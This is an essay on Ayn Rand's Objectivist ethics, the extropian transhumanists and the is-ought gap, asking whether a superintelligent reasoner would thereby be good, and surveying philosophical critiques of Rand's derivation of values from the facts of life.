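# Ayn Rand's Life-Based Ethics, the Extropians, and the Belief That a Rational Mind Would Be Benevolent

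## What were Objectivism and the extropian movement, and what is the is-ought gap?

Objectivism is the philosophy of the Russian-American novelist Ayn Rand (1905–1982), who held that what is good for a living thing follows from facts about what keeps it alive. The extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to carry human beings past their biological limits, and most of them were also libertarians. They gathered around a small Californian magazine, *Extropy*, from 1988, and around an email list from 1991. Rand's books circulated among them, and some of them thought a good deal about machines more intelligent than people. If reason can work out what is good from the facts, as Rand's ethics implies, would a mind that reasons far better than any human also be good? The answer depends largely on the is-ought gap, a puzzle older than either movement.

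### From "is" to "ought"

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that an antibiotic will clear up her chest infection. Clinical trials can settle whether that is true. If the doctor then adds, "So you ought to take it," the advice doesn't follow from the claim about the drug alone. It also depends on the aim that the patient should get well, which usually goes unstated because it is obvious. The aim is no longer obvious if the patient is ninety, is dying of something else and has refused further treatment. The drug would still clear up the infection, but whether she ought to take it is an open question.

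The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the general point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He complained that writers on morality start by stating what is and is not the case, about God or human affairs, and then suddenly switch to statements about what ought or ought not to be. They never explain how the second kind of statement follows from the first, and Hume found such a deduction "altogether inconceivable". Philosophers call the missing step the is-ought gap.

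Scholars still disagree about how strong a claim Hume was making. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant reading in the twentieth century treated it as a rule of logic that no set of purely factual premises validly yields a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare endorsed this rule and called it "Hume's Law". On one milder reading, people first get their ideas of virtue and vice by responding to facts with approval or disapproval, and can then reason from facts to moral conclusions, as Hume himself often did. The logical rule is the version that poses a problem for Rand.

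Adding that the patient wants to get well doesn't close the gap, because that desire is just another fact about her. The doctor can conclude only that she should take the drug if she wants to get well, and this advice no longer applies if she stops wanting to.

Hume also thought that reason can correct a mistaken belief about whether something exists or how to get it, but cannot choose what to aim at. He wrote that it is "not contrary to reason" for someone to prefer that the whole world be destroyed than that his own finger be scratched. Interpreters disagree about whether he thought reason at least requires people to take the known means to their ends. On either interpretation, a creature that became better at reasoning would become better at getting what it wanted, but its wants would change only where they rested on a factual mistake.

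### Ayn Rand and Objectivism

Rand grew up in St. Petersburg and lived through the Russian Revolution and the civil war. In 1925 she got permission to visit relatives in the United States, and she left intending never to return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) describes her work in Hollywood, where she read scripts and later wrote them, and the reception of *The Fountainhead* (1943), a novel that critics mostly panned but that became a best-seller by word of mouth. Her last novel was *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), which she believed contained her ideal world. In it the scientists, industrialists and writers on whom society depends go on strike, and their leader, John Galt, explains why in a long speech. By 1958 she had enough devoted readers to start an official Objectivist movement with the psychologist Nathaniel Branden, which had its own journals and lecture courses.

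Rand's fullest short statement of her moral theory is "The Objectivist Ethics", a lecture she gave at the University of Wisconsin in February 1961 and printed in *The Virtue of Selfishness* (Rand, 1964). She begins by quoting Galt, one of her characters, as the best representative of her ethics. She says one has to ask why people need a moral code at all before asking which one they should accept. In her opinion, no philosopher had given a rational answer to that first question, not even Aristotle, whom she admired most. Her own answer starts from what a living thing has to do to stay alive. She treats the is-ought gap as settled in one short paragraph, where she writes, "The fact that a living entity is, determines what it ought to do".

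Shortly before *Atlas Shrugged* came out, a book salesman at a Random House sales conference asked Rand to give the essence of her philosophy while standing on one foot. She named objective reality, reason, self-interest and capitalism. The Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes her work, reprints the answer along with her later explanations of each item:

- Reality exists independently of anyone's feelings, wishes, hopes or fears.
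- Reason, working on what the senses supply, is the only source of knowledge and the only guide to action.
- Every person is an end in himself, whose highest moral purpose is his own rational self-interest and happiness, and who should sacrifice neither himself to others nor others to himself.
- The ideal society is laissez-faire capitalism, in which people deal with one another as traders, nobody may start the use of force, and the government does nothing except protect rights.

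Philosophers call the ethical tenet rational egoism. It is "rational" because Rand did not think that whatever a person happens to want is in his interest; he has to find out what is, by thinking. She held that her case for capitalism depended on egoism, and egoism on reason, and in 1971 she wrote that she advocated reason first, then egoism, then capitalism. If people apply reason consistently, she wrote, "all the rest follows". Hume would have denied that reasoning can establish so much.

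Few academic philosophers have taken Rand seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this partly to her contemptuous tone and partly to her habit of not considering objections. It adds that even some readers who find her conclusions original think her arguments too often fail to support them. She had a much warmer reception outside universities. The libertarian movement drew heavily on her moral defense of the minimal state, though she largely disowned the movement.

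### The extropians

Max More grew up in Bristol, England, as Max O'Connor. As a boy he read X-Men comics and drew rocket boots. According to *The Tomorrow People*, Jim McClellan's profile of him for the *Observer* (McClellan, 1995), More came to anarchism, free-market economics and life extension in his teens because they seemed to be about overcoming limits. While studying philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes its clients after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy, where he met Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow.

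The two of them brought out the first issue of *Extropy* in August or September 1988. They printed fifty copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a critical portrait by an AI researcher who knew several of the people involved. It already covered life extension, machine intelligence, space exploration and uploading, which means transferring a person's mind to a computer. An early subtitle was "Vaccine for Future Shock", according to Deku-shrub, who tracked down most of the back issues. It later became "Journal of Transhumanist Thought". The wiki entry Reboil's *Extropy* counts seventeen issues up to 1996. In the second issue, More, still signing himself O'Connor, reviewed *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec's book about intelligent machines as humanity's successors. A 1993 issue, whose contents page survives in the Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2*, had articles by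 Moravec, by Hal Finney on electronic cash, and by More on transforming oneself by technology, as well as one on nanocomputers.

"Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. In the Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy*, More explains it as a metaphor for intelligence, order, vitality and the drive to improve, and insists that it is not a real force. He also describes the principles as open to revision rather than eternal truths.

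In 1992 More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, the movement's formal organization. More recalled in a 2023 comment at Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, that two graduate students with no money had started it. The mailing list opened in 1991, the first conference took place in 1994 and the website followed in 1996. According to the Extropy Institute, the fifth conference, Extro 5, met in San Jose in June 2001. When McClellan visited in early 1995, the institute's office was an upstairs room in More's apartment. It had about 360 paid-up members, and another 500 people checked the mailing list. By Goertzel's count, the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997.

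Goertzel reports that the great majority of extropians were radical libertarians. More, for example, told McClellan that pollution would fall if somebody owned the oceans and the air. McClellan lists Rand's ideas among the movement's influences, along with Friedrich Hayek's economics, Nietzsche, comic books and chaos theory, so it is unclear how much of the movement's thinking came from Rand.

The extropians agreed less about machines. Moravec told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that it hardly mattered what people did, since robots would leave them behind "like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel thought Moravec was at least partly playing devil's advocate, but the remark shows that an extropian could look forward to superior machines without expecting them to care much about people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the younger extropians, hoped instead to write a program that could improve its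 own code, let it become more intelligent than its makers, and leave it to solve the other problems, such as aging and nanotechnology.

A machine of that kind is called a superintelligence. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as a mind that far outdoes even the most gifted people at nearly everything, including scientific creativity, "general wisdom" and social skills. The definition leaves open what the mind is made of. If wisdom includes good character, then superintelligences are good by definition, and the interesting question is whether a machine could be brilliant at everything else and lack wisdom in that sense. So it seems better to read the definition as a list of abilities and treat the machine's aims separately.

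### Knowing what is right, acting on it, and being kind

A superintelligence could discover what is right only if there is something to discover. Moral realists believe there is. They take "slavery is wrong" to report a fact, much as "the cat is black" does, and they think at least some such claims are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists agree on this much, and some accounts add that the moral facts must be independent of human thought and practice. The stronger version is relevant here because it holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Rand comes close to this view. She held that wishing cannot make a thing good, though what is good is always good *for* some particular living creature and depends on that creature's nature.

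Suppose that realism is true and that the machine finds the moral facts. People who expect it to act on them often rely, knowingly or not, on motivational internalism, the view that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without having at least some motivation to do it. Externalists reply that the judgment motivates only when combined with a desire, such as the desire to be a decent person, which a mind might lack. The test case is the "amoralist", someone who seems perfectly rational, agrees that an action is wrong, and doesn't care. Externalists think such people exist. Internalists generally say they are impossible, and that anyone who seems to be one either hasn't grasped what "wrong" means or is only using the word for what other people call wrong.

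A much more ambitious form of internalism comes closest to the hope for a benevolent machine. The philosopher J. L. Mackie found it in Plato, whose philosopher-kings can safely hold unlimited power because knowing the Good will by itself impel them to pursue it, whatever else they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) makes clear that contemporary philosophers have rejected this view. In the internalism they do defend, moral judgment brings only *some* motivation, which a stronger desire can outweigh, so it would be a weak safeguard in a very powerful mind.

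A person can also act on a moral judgment without being kind. Suppose a pharmacist realizes after closing time that he has given a customer the wrong pills, and knows that he ought to phone her. If he goes home untroubled, he is the amoralist. He might instead phone because he believes that a pharmacist must correct his mistakes, while feeling nothing for the customer. His assistant, who has no opinions about duty, might phone because she is fond of the customer and can't bear the thought of her being ill. That same fondness might also lead the assistant to do something wrong, such as slipping the customer sleeping tablets that the customer shouldn't have.

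In Rand's ethics, doing right is clearly different from being kind, because the right act for the pharmacist is the one that serves his own life and happiness, rationally understood. He may have excellent self-interested reasons to pick up the phone, such as his business, his reputation and his self-respect. Concern for the customer would have to come from somewhere else, unless Rand could show that a rational person's own interest includes it.

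## How did Rand derive values from the facts of life?

To explain why people need a moral code, Rand (1961) first asked what a value is and why anything has values. She thought that philosophers who skipped these questions had left ethics to whim, by which she meant a desire whose cause a person neither knows nor cares to find out. It made little difference to her whether the whim was one's own, society's or God's.

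Her answer runs through a series of short steps. She doesn't number them, but they go roughly like this:

1. A value is "that which one acts to gain and/or keep".
2. A value is always a value *to* someone and *for* something. There has to be an agent that can act towards a goal and that faces an alternative, so that success or failure makes a difference to it.
3. The one fundamental alternative is "existence or nonexistence".
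4. Only living things face it. Matter changes its form but never goes out of existence, whereas an organism stays alive only as long as it acts in certain ways.
5. A series of means has to lead to some final end, or there would be no point in any of them. Life is the only thing that is "an end in itself".
6. An organism's own life is therefore its ultimate value. It is also its standard of value: whatever furthers that life is good for the organism, and whatever threatens it is bad.

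Rand's opening definition of value is broad, since people act to gain heroin as well as bread. She starts there because she believed that every concept must lead back to something people can observe, as Moen explains in *Is Life the Ultimate Value?* (2012). A six-year-old can use the word "mortgage" without grasping it, and Moen thinks philosophers should take care not to use "value" in the same way. People can observe behavior aimed at a goal, such as a cat running to catch a mouse and the mouse running to get away. Each animal is a valuer, what it is after is its value, and the running is the valuing. In a world without living things, these words would describe nothing. Moen compares talk of value in such a world to talk of libraries where there are no books. Rand called this kind of mistake the "stolen concept", which means using an idea after giving up what it depends on.

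The Objectivist philosopher David Kelley uses shopping for shoes to explain the part about alternatives. A pair of shoes is a value to the shopper because she is looking for them, must act to get them, and will be more comfortable or better dressed if she succeeds. Kelley argues in *Choosing Life* (2010) that such differences ultimately matter because of the difference between living and dying. Food, for example, matters because starvation kills. Rand thought an indestructible robot could have no values because nothing could help or harm it.

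Rand still has to explain why life is the final goal. People want money to buy food, and they want food to stay healthy. Aristotle had already argued that such a series must end in something people want for its own sake. Rand ends it at life because being alive consists of feeding, growing and healing, and these activities also keep the organism alive. Moen says that valuing both sustains life and is part of what life consists of. If that is right, living needs no further goal to give it a point.

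### From a potato plant to a person

A potato plant in dry soil faces Rand's alternative in its simplest form. It lives if its roots reach water and dies if they don't. So water is good for it and blight is bad for it, and a botanist can establish both without considering anyone's feelings. Rand adds in a footnote that "goal-directed" means only that a plant's automatic processes result in keeping it alive, not that the plant has a purpose. Those processes may fail in a drought, but the plant cannot choose to act against its own survival.

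Animals have to go and find their food, so they need some form of awareness. The simplest ones, in Rand's account, have only sensations. Higher animals perceive whole objects, and their parents can teach them to hunt or hide. She believed animals know automatically, through their senses, what to pursue and what to avoid. When that knowledge is inadequate, they die, as when one stands paralyzed on a railroad track in front of a train.

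Suppose a settler who lives alone comes across the potato plant. She knows from her hunger that she needs food, but she has to work out that the tubers will feed her and the berries will poison her, and then apply this to plants she hasn't seen yet. Frost ruins potatoes, so she must build a cellar. She must also save some of the crop to plant in spring, though in February she may be hungry enough to eat it. All this takes concepts such as "poison", "frost" and "next year", each of which covers any number of cases. Rand calls the faculty that works with concepts reason, and concludes that it is the basic means of survival for human beings, much as roots are for the plant.

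But reasoning isn't automatic, and a person can choose to think or let her mind drift. The settler may avoid counting the potatoes because she is afraid of the answer. Rand regarded this choice between focusing and not focusing as the most important fact about human beings, and she thought it made them the only living things that can act to destroy themselves. For Rand, ethics is advice about how to live, which the settler needs and the potato plant doesn't.

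This also explains why Rand thought people would need morality on a desert island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her with the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who also treated morality as a means of staying alive but thought it depended on an agreement among people. Although the settler has nobody to make an agreement with, she can still ruin herself by refusing to think.

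### Survival "qua man" and the virtues

Rand calls her standard of value for human beings "man's survival *qua* man" (*qua* is Latin for "in the capacity of"). She means whatever a rational being needs to survive over a whole lifetime, in everything that is open to choice. She explicitly rules out survival on any terms, such as giving in to a thug's every demand to live another week, because each kind of organism has to live by its own means. An animal that stopped moving and waited for the soil to feed it would starve, and Rand thought that people who give up reason are attempting something just as hopeless.

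A man who moves in nearby and lives by robbing the settler's cellar seems like an obvious counterexample. Rand replies that the thief can eat only because somebody else thought and worked, and that he is destroying the person he depends on. If the settler starves or leaves, the thief will have an empty cellar and will not know how to grow potatoes. She says people like him may get what they want for a while, but they destroy their victims and themselves. As evidence she offers "any criminal or any dictatorship".

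Her reply depends on taking a long view. Rand says that an animal's life repeats the same cycles, while each year of a human life carries the results of the years before it. *On Life and Value within Objectivist Ethics* (Touchstone, 2018) compares living from moment to moment with a yearly income, and a lifetime with the capital value of an asset. A robbery may bring in more this year than honest work, but the robber risks his life, and with it everything he could have earned in his working years.

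Rand distinguishes the standard of value, which is the same for everyone, from each person's purpose, which is that person's own life. Her argument leads to egoism because it holds that the ultimate value of any organism is *its own* life. The settler and her neighbor should therefore each use ethics as a guide to looking after themselves. Rand makes the further claim that their interests will not conflict if both are rational.

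Rand defines a virtue as the act by which one gains or keeps a value. Her three main values are reason, purpose and self-esteem, and the virtues that go with them are rationality, productiveness and pride.

For Rand, rationality means relying on reason in everything and never putting a wish above a fact. The settler is being rational when she counts the potatoes. Rand treats several familiar virtues as parts of rationality. Independence is living by one's own judgment, integrity is not giving up one's convictions to please others, and honesty is never trying to fake reality. Justice means neither seeking nor granting what a person hasn't earned. The basic vice is refusing to look at the facts, but ignorance alone is not a vice.

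Productiveness is the work by which people change their surroundings to suit themselves, as the settler does when she builds her cellar. The work can be grand or modest, so long as people use their minds as fully as they can. Pride is harder to connect with survival. Rand calls it "moral ambitiousness", and it involves working on one's own character and refusing to accept unearned guilt. It supports survival psychologically, because people have to think their lives are worth sustaining if they are to make the effort.

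Darryl Wright, a philosopher who has studied Rand's notebooks, illustrates this in New Ideal's *Ayn Rand's Ethics* with an example from *Atlas Shrugged*. The steelmaker Hank Rearden despises himself for having an affair. Rand thinks the affair is justified, but Rearden's guilt allows government officials to blackmail him into signing away the metal he invented.

Wright also finds that Rand didn't always put rationality first. In *The Fountainhead*, and in a nonfiction book she worked on from 1943 to 1945 but never finished, she treated independence as the basic virtue. She seems to have thought then that only the presence of other people could tempt anyone to stop thinking. In June 1945 she wrote herself a reminder to deal first with a man alone on a desert island, and added, "Morality is not social". Such a man has nobody to depend on, so rationality matters much more to him than independence.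 Wright suspects she changed her mind while working out the villains of *Atlas Shrugged*, who evade facts even when nobody else is involved.

### Pleasure, pain and objective value

According to Rand, people get their first idea of good and bad from physical pleasure and pain, long before they study ethics. Nobody decides what will hurt, because the body already has a standard, which is its own life. Pain warns that something is damaging the body, and pleasure signals that things are going as they should. Rand points to the rare children who cannot feel pain, and says they do not survive for long because a small cut can turn into a deadly infection before they notice it. If she is right, a child's first evaluations are responses to facts about what keeps it alive.

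Emotions do a similar job, but Rand thought their standard wasn't innate. She saw joy and fear as quick estimates of whether something helps or threatens a person's values, which come from that person's thinking or failure to think. Rand compares the emotions to a computer that the mind has to program. A sadist has programmed his badly, so he enjoys things that damage his own life. This is why she says that happiness can be the purpose of ethics but not its standard. The settler is right to want to be happy, but she can't decide what to do with the seed potatoes by asking what would make her happy tonight.

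Rand calls values objective, in contrast to the intrinsic and subjectivist views. On the intrinsic view, some things are good in themselves, whether or not anyone benefits. Moen's example is the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that a beautiful world would have value even with nobody there to enjoy it. On the subjectivist view, things are good because people want them or feel strongly about them. Rand holds that value is a relation between a thing and a living being. Colorado beetles thrive on potato leaves, which would poison the settler. A chemist could not find any goodness or badness in the leaf by itself, and the settler can't make it good for her by wishing. Rand concludes that people must discover the good rather than invent it. For Wright, this gives Rand's ethics a kind of objectivity continuous with that of science.

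Human values have to be pursued as well as discovered. Kelley remarks that pepper spray would be useful to a gazelle among lions, but a gazelle can't try to get any, so it doesn't value it. In a passage that the Ayn Rand Institute reprints, Rand says that forcing a good on someone is like providing him with a picture gallery and cutting out his eyes. The Objectivist philosopher Gregory Salmieri developed this side of her view in a 2025 talk. He argues in New Ideal's *Values Are Made, Not Found* that people have to choose, learn and practice valuing. The facts determine what would serve the settler's life, but she has to make it one of her goals.

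### The choice to live

A person, unlike a potato plant, can choose whether to go on living. In a later essay, "Causality Versus Duty", Rand writes that to live is a person's "basic act of choice". She describes ethics as guidance on how to carry out that choice, and adds that if a person does not choose to live, "nature will take its course."

Rand attacked the idea of duty, an obligation that binds people whatever their goals are, which she associated with the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. She thought every "must" depends on an "if". People must eat if they want to survive, and they must work if they want to eat. Working requires thinking, and thinking requires looking at reality. The settler must keep the seed potatoes if she wants a crop, and she needs the crop only if she wants to live.

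Rand's "ought" is therefore conditional, like a doctor's advice to take an antibiotic if one wants to get well. Kelley similarly compares moral principles to the rules of health, which apply only to people who want to be healthy. But getting well is one aim among many, and Rand believed that every other aim depends on life. Once a person has chosen to live, she cannot consistently put golf, chocolate éclairs or the proletarian revolution (Kelley's examples) at the top of her list, because such things are valuable only for the difference they make to her life. The most attractive feature of the argument is that it reduces countless seemingly arbitrary choices about what to value to a single choice that nearly everyone has already made, after which the facts are supposed to settle the rest.

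Rand hadn't always based morality on a choice. Wright reports that in her unfinished book she based it on an axiom, "Man exists and must survive as man." By an axiom she meant a self-evident truth that people have to accept even to deny it. "Man exists" might qualify, but "must survive" can't be a law of nature, since people sometimes kill themselves, and someone could apparently deny it without contradiction. Rand imagined a reader asking why he had to regard his own survival as desirable. She replied that he didn't have to, but that he should then admit it and "get out of the way". By the time she wrote Galt's speech, she had given up the moral axiom, and Galt bases his morality on the axiom that existence exists and on "a single choice: to live".

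Kelley defends this change by going back to the definition of value. If a value is something one acts to gain or keep, then an animal that stops struggling and waits for the predator to kill it no longer values its life. Instinct normally keeps animals committed to living, but people have to choose to live. Few people can remember making such a choice, but it needn't happen all at once. Touchstone suggests that people make it throughout their lives, whenever they think instead of evading.

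Kelley says no one can be wrong to refuse to choose life, because the choice comes before morality and there is nothing yet to judge it by. The philosopher Douglas Rasmussen disagrees. As Moen describes his view, life is valuable because of what it is, and the choice to live only commits people to doing what they already ought to do. Rasmussen has some support in a 1962 essay by Nathaniel Branden, which Rand approved. *The Choice to Live Reconsidered* (Hardin, 2011) quotes Branden as saying that a man is free not to take life as his goal but "cannot claim the sanction of reason" if he refuses.

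This disagreement came up again in a 2010 online debate about Rand held by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Roderick Long, in Cato Unbound's *The Winnowing of Ayn Rand* (2010), argued that she wavered, because she placed the choice to live outside morality, yet her contempt for people who reject life suggests that she thought they were doing something wrong. Michael Huemer, in Cato Unbound's *Instrumentalist Egoism* (2010), took "Causality Versus Duty" at face value and read Rand as holding that people choose their goals and that reason can criticize only actions that don't fit those goals. Huemer's reading seems the better one for that essay, which is also later than Branden's and in Rand's own words, but it is harder to reconcile with the rest of her writing.

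### Staying alive or living well

Rand's idea of choosing to live can be read in two ways. On the survival reading, the goal is to stay alive, and everything else, including virtue and happiness, is a means to that. On the flourishing reading, the goal is to live well as a rational being, and virtue and happiness are part of living well.

The survival reading fits the biological part of "The Objectivist Ethics", where Rand says that all the functions of an organism serve one goal, "the maintenance of the organism's life". It also fits "Causality Versus Duty", in which, as Huemer observes, living seems to mean simply not dying. Kelley accepts this reading. According to Saint-André (1993), in *A Philosophy for Living on Earth*, Kelley argued that every virtue must improve a person's prospects of self-preservation, because only the alternative of existence or nonexistence can keep moral judgments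 from being arbitrary. He thinks that a being who survives by reason must also satisfy psychological needs, including self-esteem, friendship and the enjoyment of art, so he doesn't recommend a grim life spent avoiding accidents.

The clearest passage for the flourishing reading is in *Atlas Shrugged*, which calls happiness "the purpose, the sanction and the meaning of life". Neera Badhwar, who quotes it in Cato Unbound's *Ayn Rand's Significance* (2010), considers this the dominant view in the novels, whose heroes risk their freedom and their lives for a life worth living. "The Objectivist Ethics" also supports this reading. It describes reason, purpose and self-esteem as both the means to one's life and "the realization of" it, which suggests that they are more than tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the flourishing reading into a life of virtue and a happy life, since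 a person might live virtuously and still be miserable.

The two readings can lead to different choices. Long points out that working for a living is usually a better plan than searching the gutter for winning lottery tickets, but that anyone who happens to see a winning ticket there has every reason to pick it up. If honesty is only a good plan for staying alive, then by the same reasoning people should cheat when it is safe. On the survival reading, a settler who finds an absent neighbor's cellar unlocked has to work out whether stealing would be safe in the long run. On the flourishing reading, she would be worse off as a thief even if nobody found out, because honest work is part of the life she wants. Long thinks this is clearly why the heroes of Rand's novels don't cheat their customers.

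Rand would probably have refused to choose between maintaining one's life and pursuing happiness, which she described as "two aspects of the same achievement". Saint-André tries to keep them together by treating life as something people can live more or less fully. Nobody dies for lack of art, he says, but a life with art is more complete. He also notes that people in communist Eastern Europe lived about as long as people in the West. Rand's objection to communism therefore looks stronger if societies are judged by how well they allow people to live by reason, rather than only by how long people live.

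In another contribution to Cato Unbound (2010), Huemer doubts that Rand had a settled position. He finds the flourishing reading far more plausible as ethics, and says he wouldn't have been impressed by *Atlas Shrugged* if its heroes had been centenarians studying actuarial tables. But he thinks the survival reading is more clearly connected to the foundations she was trying to lay, and her premises support him on this. They contrast existence with nonexistence, and she introduces the idea of living well only later, with the words "qua man".

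## Does the argument get from "is" to "ought"?

Rand's critics have mostly looked for a missing premise. The historian Patrick O'Neil, in *Ayn Rand and the Is-Ought Problem* (1983), reduces her argument to three steps: every human being needs a certain system of values in order to survive, you are a human being, so you should adopt that system. The conclusion doesn't follow unless people ought to do whatever their survival requires. Rand could add that premise, but it is itself an "ought", and she would have to justify it. If she begins instead with "if you wish to survive", the argument is valid but, like the doctor's advice, gives no reason to act to anyone who lacks that wish. O'Neil concludes that Objectivist ethics is "thoroughly subjective", the opposite of what Rand intended.

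### Does valuing anything commit a person to valuing life?

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher at Harvard, raised a version of this problem in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). Rand says that life makes values possible, but Nozick objected that this doesn't make life a value, let alone the highest one. For example, a woman with a headache may value an aspirin only because her head hurts, but she doesn't value the headache. *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a blog post that disagrees with him, recounts that he also doubted that only living things can have values, since someone might program a machine to have them.

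Even if life is valuable, a person might value something else more. Nozick mentioned the greatest happiness of the greatest number. The philosopher Eric Mack later added that people could treat staying alive as a means to serving God, the common good or the environment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Objectivists answer that anyone who consistently pursued some other ultimate end would die. The Ayn Rand Society's blog, Check Your Premises, reprints the passage. This answer is hard to believe, since a nun who has given her life to God still eats so that she can run her hospital.

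Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen answered Nozick in 1978 with an argument that nobody can value anything without valuing life. Rasmussen (1980), in *A Groundwork for Rights*, restated it with some changes. Applied to a woman who chooses a cup of tea, it goes roughly like this:

1. She values the tea.
2. She couldn't value the tea unless she were alive.
3. Anyone who values a thing must also value whatever makes it possible for her to value it.
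4. So she values her life.

Rasmussen modeled his argument on Aristotle's defense of the principle of non-contradiction, which holds that a thing can't both be and not be so at the same time and in the same respect. Aristotle pointed out that anyone who denies the principle has to say something definite, and so relies on it even in denying it. He didn't try to prove it from anything more basic. Rasmussen thought moral skeptics were in the same position. A skeptic who asks why he should live in accord with his nature wants an answer, so he already values something, which by the third line of the argument means that he values his life.

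The headache example shows that the third line is the weak one. Den Uyl and Rasmussen could reply that a headache makes only one desire possible, whereas life makes all of them possible. But Rand held that only beings that can die have values. If people had to value whatever makes all valuing possible, they would have to value being able to die, and she clearly didn't think they had to.

O'Neil also asked when the woman has to be alive. If she chooses tea at noon, she must be alive at noon, but she already is, and no decision she makes then can change that. Her decisions affect only whether she is alive later. So there is nothing illogical about someone wanting a lunch of deadly mushrooms more than he wants to go on living. Den Uyl and Rasmussen had also argued that death can't be an ultimate goal because nobody has to do anything to stay dead. O'Neil replied that dying at a particular time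 may take a good deal of ingenuity and courage. Den Uyl and Rasmussen defended their interpretation in a rejoinder the same year, *In Defense of Natural End Ethics* (1983), but O'Neil seems right that choosing something now doesn't commit anyone to wanting to be alive next year.

Harry Binswanger, a philosopher and longtime associate of Rand's, took a different approach in an August 1977 letter to Nozick, which Check Your Premises has published. When Binswanger phoned some weeks later, Nozick said he might never get to the letter. In it, Binswanger imagined someone who does enough to stay alive and then spends her spare time on something unrelated to survival. He had two objections to this.

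One argument was that without referring to life we can't distinguish a goal from a mere effect. A beating heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function, partly because it keeps the animal alive. This may be a good account of hearts, but people also have intentions. A woman who builds a model cathedral out of matchsticks also gets glue on the table. The cathedral is her goal because she meant to make it, whatever it does for her health. Binswanger would say that her wanting it doesn't prove it is a value. That may be so, but then "value" no longer means simply what one acts to gain or keep.

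His other objection was that "There is no 'spare time' in regard to life." Any work on the cathedral uses up time and energy, so it either helps her survive or makes her survival a little less secure. But nearly everything people do also affects their bank balance, and it doesn't follow that money is or should be their ultimate goal.

Nozick's objection therefore stands, but a more modest claim is still defensible. Nearly everyone has a reason to stay alive, because nearly everything people want to do requires being alive. This makes life valuable as a means for as long as their other goals depend on it.

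### What people pursue and what is good for them

The most detailed attack on Rand's argument comes from Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*. He sets it out in thirteen steps, two of which (7 and 10) Rand never states but needs if the rest is to follow:

1. A thing can be valuable only *for* some particular being.
2. It is valuable for that being only if the being faces alternatives.
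3. Nothing non-living faces alternatives.
4. So only living things have values.
5. Whatever a being acts to gain or keep is a value for it.
6. Every living thing acts to stay alive, for the sake of staying alive.
7. Living things pursue nothing else for its own sake.
8. So for each living thing, only its own life is valuable for its own sake.
9. So nothing except life is valuable for its own sake.
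10. Each person ought always to promote what is valuable for him.
11. So each person ought always to promote his own life.
12. Nobody can live without being rational.
13. So everyone ought to be completely rational.

Huemer counts eight "fatal flaws" in the argument, some more serious than others. Against step 3, he says that a cloud has to keep absorbing water to last. Rasmussen had considered sofas and boulders, and answered that such things may or may not last, but they don't achieve their existence by acting. That seems right about a sofa, but it is harder to say why a plant acts when it absorbs water and a cloud doesn't. Huemer's objection to step 12 is stronger. Many people occasionally ignore unwelcome facts and survive, so the need to survive supports being rational most of the time, which is less than Rand claims in step 13.

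The main problem starts at step 5, because "value" can mean either what somebody wants or thinks good, or what really is good. A smoker acts to get cigarettes, so they are a value for him in the first sense. In that sense step 5 is more or less true, but step 8 is then only a claim about what living things pursue, not about whether they are right to pursue it. In the second sense step 5 is false, because cigarettes are bad for the smoker even though he acts to get them. Rand herself insisted that people often pursue what harms them.

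Her defenders can reply that she didn't confuse the two. Moen points out that she has both a descriptive and a normative definition of value, and he thinks she developed the second from the first. Bissell (2024), in *Individualistic Perfectionism versus Objectivism*, also quotes her separate definition of the good as what furthers an organism's life. As Den Uyl and Rasmussen (2024) summarize his view, something can be potentially good for a person before it is actually good for her. It becomes actually good only when she encounters it and her body or mind responds to it as meeting a need. Lemons, for example, were potentially good for sailors with scurvy long before anyone knew it, and became actually good once the sailors ate them.

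This is a fair answer to the charge of confusion, but it makes step 8 harder to reach. Once Rand separates what organisms pursue from what is good for them, she can't use the first as evidence for the second. She needs another reason to think only survival is good for them. Defining the good as what furthers life doesn't supply one, since a hedonist could just as well define it as what gives pleasure.

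Huemer's harshest criticism is of step 10, which he says "essentially just is ethical egoism", the view Rand was supposed to be proving. He imagines an altruist who has been promoting other people's pleasure. After learning from Rand that life is the only thing valuable for anybody, the altruist promotes their lives instead.

Roderick Long gives a partial answer in *Biology and Interests* (Cato Unbound, 2010). He agrees that nobody has to care about what is good for some other creature, such as a virus. But he thinks a person who sees that something is good for *her* has to value it, because she can't step outside her own point of view. She can't coherently say "This is good for me, but I don't value it," just as she can't coherently say "It's raining, but I don't believe it is," even though it could be raining without her believing it.

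The comparison may be too strong, since severely depressed people seem to say the first kind of thing and mean it. If Long is right, though, everyone has at least some reason to pursue her own good. That is a real "ought", and it doesn't depend on a special choice to be selfish. But it is much weaker than step 10, because it leaves a person free to value other people's good too and leaves open whether she may prey on them.

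### What if someone doesn't choose to live?

Rand's later essay "Causality Versus Duty" avoids some of these problems by starting with the choice to live. A woman who has made that choice doesn't need a proof that she values her life. But if she had no reason to make it, she could just as reasonably have refused, and then nothing in Rand's ethics would apply to her. Moen calls this "the problem of subjectivity".

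Binswanger, like Kelley, accepted it, and told Nozick that one can't say people ought to choose to live. Darryl Wright, whom Moen quotes, raises a problem for this view. A suicide terrorist who hates life doesn't seem to have chosen to live, but it is very hard to accept that he therefore has no moral obligations.

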